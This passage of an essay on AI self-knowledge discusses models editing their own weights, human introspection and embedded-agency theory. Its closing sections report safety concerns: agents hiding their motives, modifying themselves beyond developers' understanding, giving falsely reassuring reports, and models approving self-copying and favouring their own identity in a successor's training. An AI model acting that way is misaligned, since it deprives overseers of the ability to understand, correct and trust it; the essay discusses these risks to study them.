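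The model compared its activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. At layer 8, the averages differed along some direction *u*, scaled to length 1. It then edited the two tables of weights through which that layer passes on its results:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,u u^{\top} W$$

If the layer would have written 10 units along *u*, it now writes 9.5, and whatever it writes at right angles to *u* stays the same. In the model's own tests, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. Only finished answers count as correct, so at most 70.4% of the edited model's answers can have hit the limit before finishing, compared with the forecast of 80.5%. The forecast failed because the model had acted on it, although some of the drop comes from the choice of problems, since the unedited model also did a little better in these tests than its first results implied. On 490 new problems with a longer limit,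 accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The model learned about its tendency from its graded answers, not from reading its weights. It located the problem in its activations and made the change in its weights.

A model that edits its weights in response to a forecast can get a new forecast by testing the edited copy, and the process can end there. The original forecast still holds for the unedited model, so it is the baseline for judging whether the edit helped. In three tests of the final edit, 24 answers changed from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. The model then stopped editing, so a forecast from those tests describes the weights that go into use. An agent that made another edit after every test would always have an outdated forecast, much like the agent that does the opposite of each prediction.

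Fan and colleagues' later sessions show a simpler way for self-knowledge to become outdated. Over eight sessions, the 27-billion-weight model submitted three edits, each of which replaced the version in use. But every session began from the original weights, so after the first submission the model was inspecting an older version of the system it was trying to improve.

### The skull

People can't list their synapses, and nobody can overwrite them directly. A brain scan gives a person a little of the access that a network gets from its weight file. It can reveal a tumour, but not a distrust of people who arrive late. The person also relies on a radiologist to interpret the scan, as a network may rely on tools to interpret its weights.

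Neurofeedback is closer to reading activations. A person watches a live measure of her brain activity, perhaps as a bar on a screen, and tries to raise it. People can learn to shift some of these signals, often without being able to say how. Researchers dispute how much this helps with medical conditions. When Aoki and colleagues gave language models a similar task, the effects were small and inconsistent.

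A person using neurofeedback can easily tell whether the signal on the screen is her own. If the bar jumps whenever she closes her eyes, it almost certainly is. A network could test a live recording of activations in the same way, by changing its own activations and checking whether the recording changes too. A file of weights on a disk doesn't respond to the network's activations, so the network has to run the file and compare the outputs with its own.

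The skull protects people from precise tampering, though not from all outside causes, as the mushroom and anvil examples show. It also keeps them from testing changes on a copy of themselves. Someone who wonders how a drug would change her has to take it, and if it goes badly she has no earlier version to restore. Qwen could try an edit on a copy and then delete the copy. A network with write access can therefore test changes more safely, provided that somebody keeps the original, but it is also easier to tamper with.

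### Looking at a mind and making it up

People know a good deal about their own minds without a brain scan. The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war answers by thinking about the state of the world, not by looking inward. Her conclusion about the war is also her answer about what she believes. *The Puzzle of Transparency* examines how this can work, since facts about armies and treaties are not facts about her mind. Evans did little to explain it, according to the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025).

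Richard Moran explains this by saying that she forms her belief rather than discovering it. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) quotes his claim that people can know their attitudes without evidence or observation of themselves. McGeer calls this "maker's knowledge" and contrasts it with the knowledge of an accurate detector. Others think that self-knowledge rests on observation or inference. Doyle (2022), in *Knowing Your Mind by Making Up Your Mind Without Changing Your Mind*, finds it plausible that a realistic account needs both approaches.

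A loan-screening model could answer the question "Will you reject this applicant?" by considering the application and deciding, or by predicting its decision from its weights and past decisions. Reading the weights always belongs to the second approach, in which the model treats itself as an object of study. The two approaches can give different answers. The model might have rejected nine out of ten similar applicants, even though nothing in this application counts against the person. If it found no reason to reject this applicant and so approved the loan, it would know its decision because it had made it.

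An agent has maker's knowledge of what it will do only if its decisions control what happens next, and a language model's decisions sometimes don't. On some of Fan and colleagues' problems, the unedited 27-billion-weight model found the right result, then kept repeating that it would write its response and ran out of tokens without doing so. Changing the weights helped with this failure. Inspecting a model from the outside is therefore most useful for habits that its own decisions don't control.

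### Agents that predict themselves

The theory of embedded agency has begun to include self-prediction. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* don't know which universe they live in. Every candidate universe contains the agent as well as its surroundings, so the agents are also unsure which policy, or rule for choosing actions, they are following. When such an agent considers an action, it gives more weight to the universes in which it would take that action.

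Access to its weights changes how an agent treats its copies. Suppose two agents each decide whether to share a resource. If both share, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

- An agent that keeps itself separate from the world assumes that its own choice says nothing about the other's. If it gives the other a 50% chance of sharing, then sharing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points and refusing is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so it refuses.
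- An embedded agent might think it 90% likely that the other will choose as it does. Sharing is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and refusing 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it shares.

Causal decision theorists would still refuse, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. For anyone who accepts the embedded agent's reasoning, a weights file is useful because an agent can find out that another runs on the same weights by checking whether their files are identical, without interpreting the numbers in them.

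Self-prediction does not guarantee accurate self-knowledge. An embedded agent may believe that any departure from its habits would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never departs from them and never finds out that it was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. The paper's ideal agents, like reflective AIXI, can't be computed and depend on a shared oracle. Write access raises the question of how such an agent could safely modify its own decision procedure, which remains open.

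### Do trained agents need the theory?

Demski and Garrabrant think embedded agents need new theory, partly because an agent's own parts can change and work against each other. The opposing view is that training produces agents that cope without it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers some support for this view. A language model predicts the next token whether that token is an observation or its own action, so a single model already covers both the agent and the world. It always returns a prediction because it doesn't simulate itself simulating itself. But it is still unknown whether ordinary training can approximate the ideal predictions.

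Fan and colleagues' results seem to favour the view that a capable agent can cope without a new theory of agency. The 27-billion-weight model improved itself, and withdrew its edits in five of the eight later sessions, while the smaller models either made no edit or broke their copies. Greater capability accounted for this difference. But the researchers had already told the model which weights were its own, given it a copy to edit and kept its own weights fixed while it worked. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would manage those steps by itself, which is what most concerns theorists of embedded agency.

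Some writers on AI safety worry more that an agent will learn to understand its own weights than that it will fail to. An agent that could trace its mistakes to their causes and correct them could use the same skill to hide its motives, or to change itself in ways its developers can't follow. If developers rewarded it for reassuring reports about its weights, they might train it to reassure them even when the reports were wrong. The usual reply is that systems nobody can inspect are also hard to oversee.

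Hao and Ho add the risk that comes from a model identifying with its weights. Models trained to do so approved making a copy of their own deployment in 53% of responses, compared with 15% for the original models. When they chose training material for a successor, they favoured their own idea of the self 77% of the time. None of these models had access to any weights. But an agent with a weights file has to learn that the file is its own before it can use what it finds there, and telling it "this file is you" is close to what Hao and Ho taught their models. Telling it "this file produces your answers" would be enough for it to make predictions, but nobody appears to have tested whether this milder wording avoids the effect.
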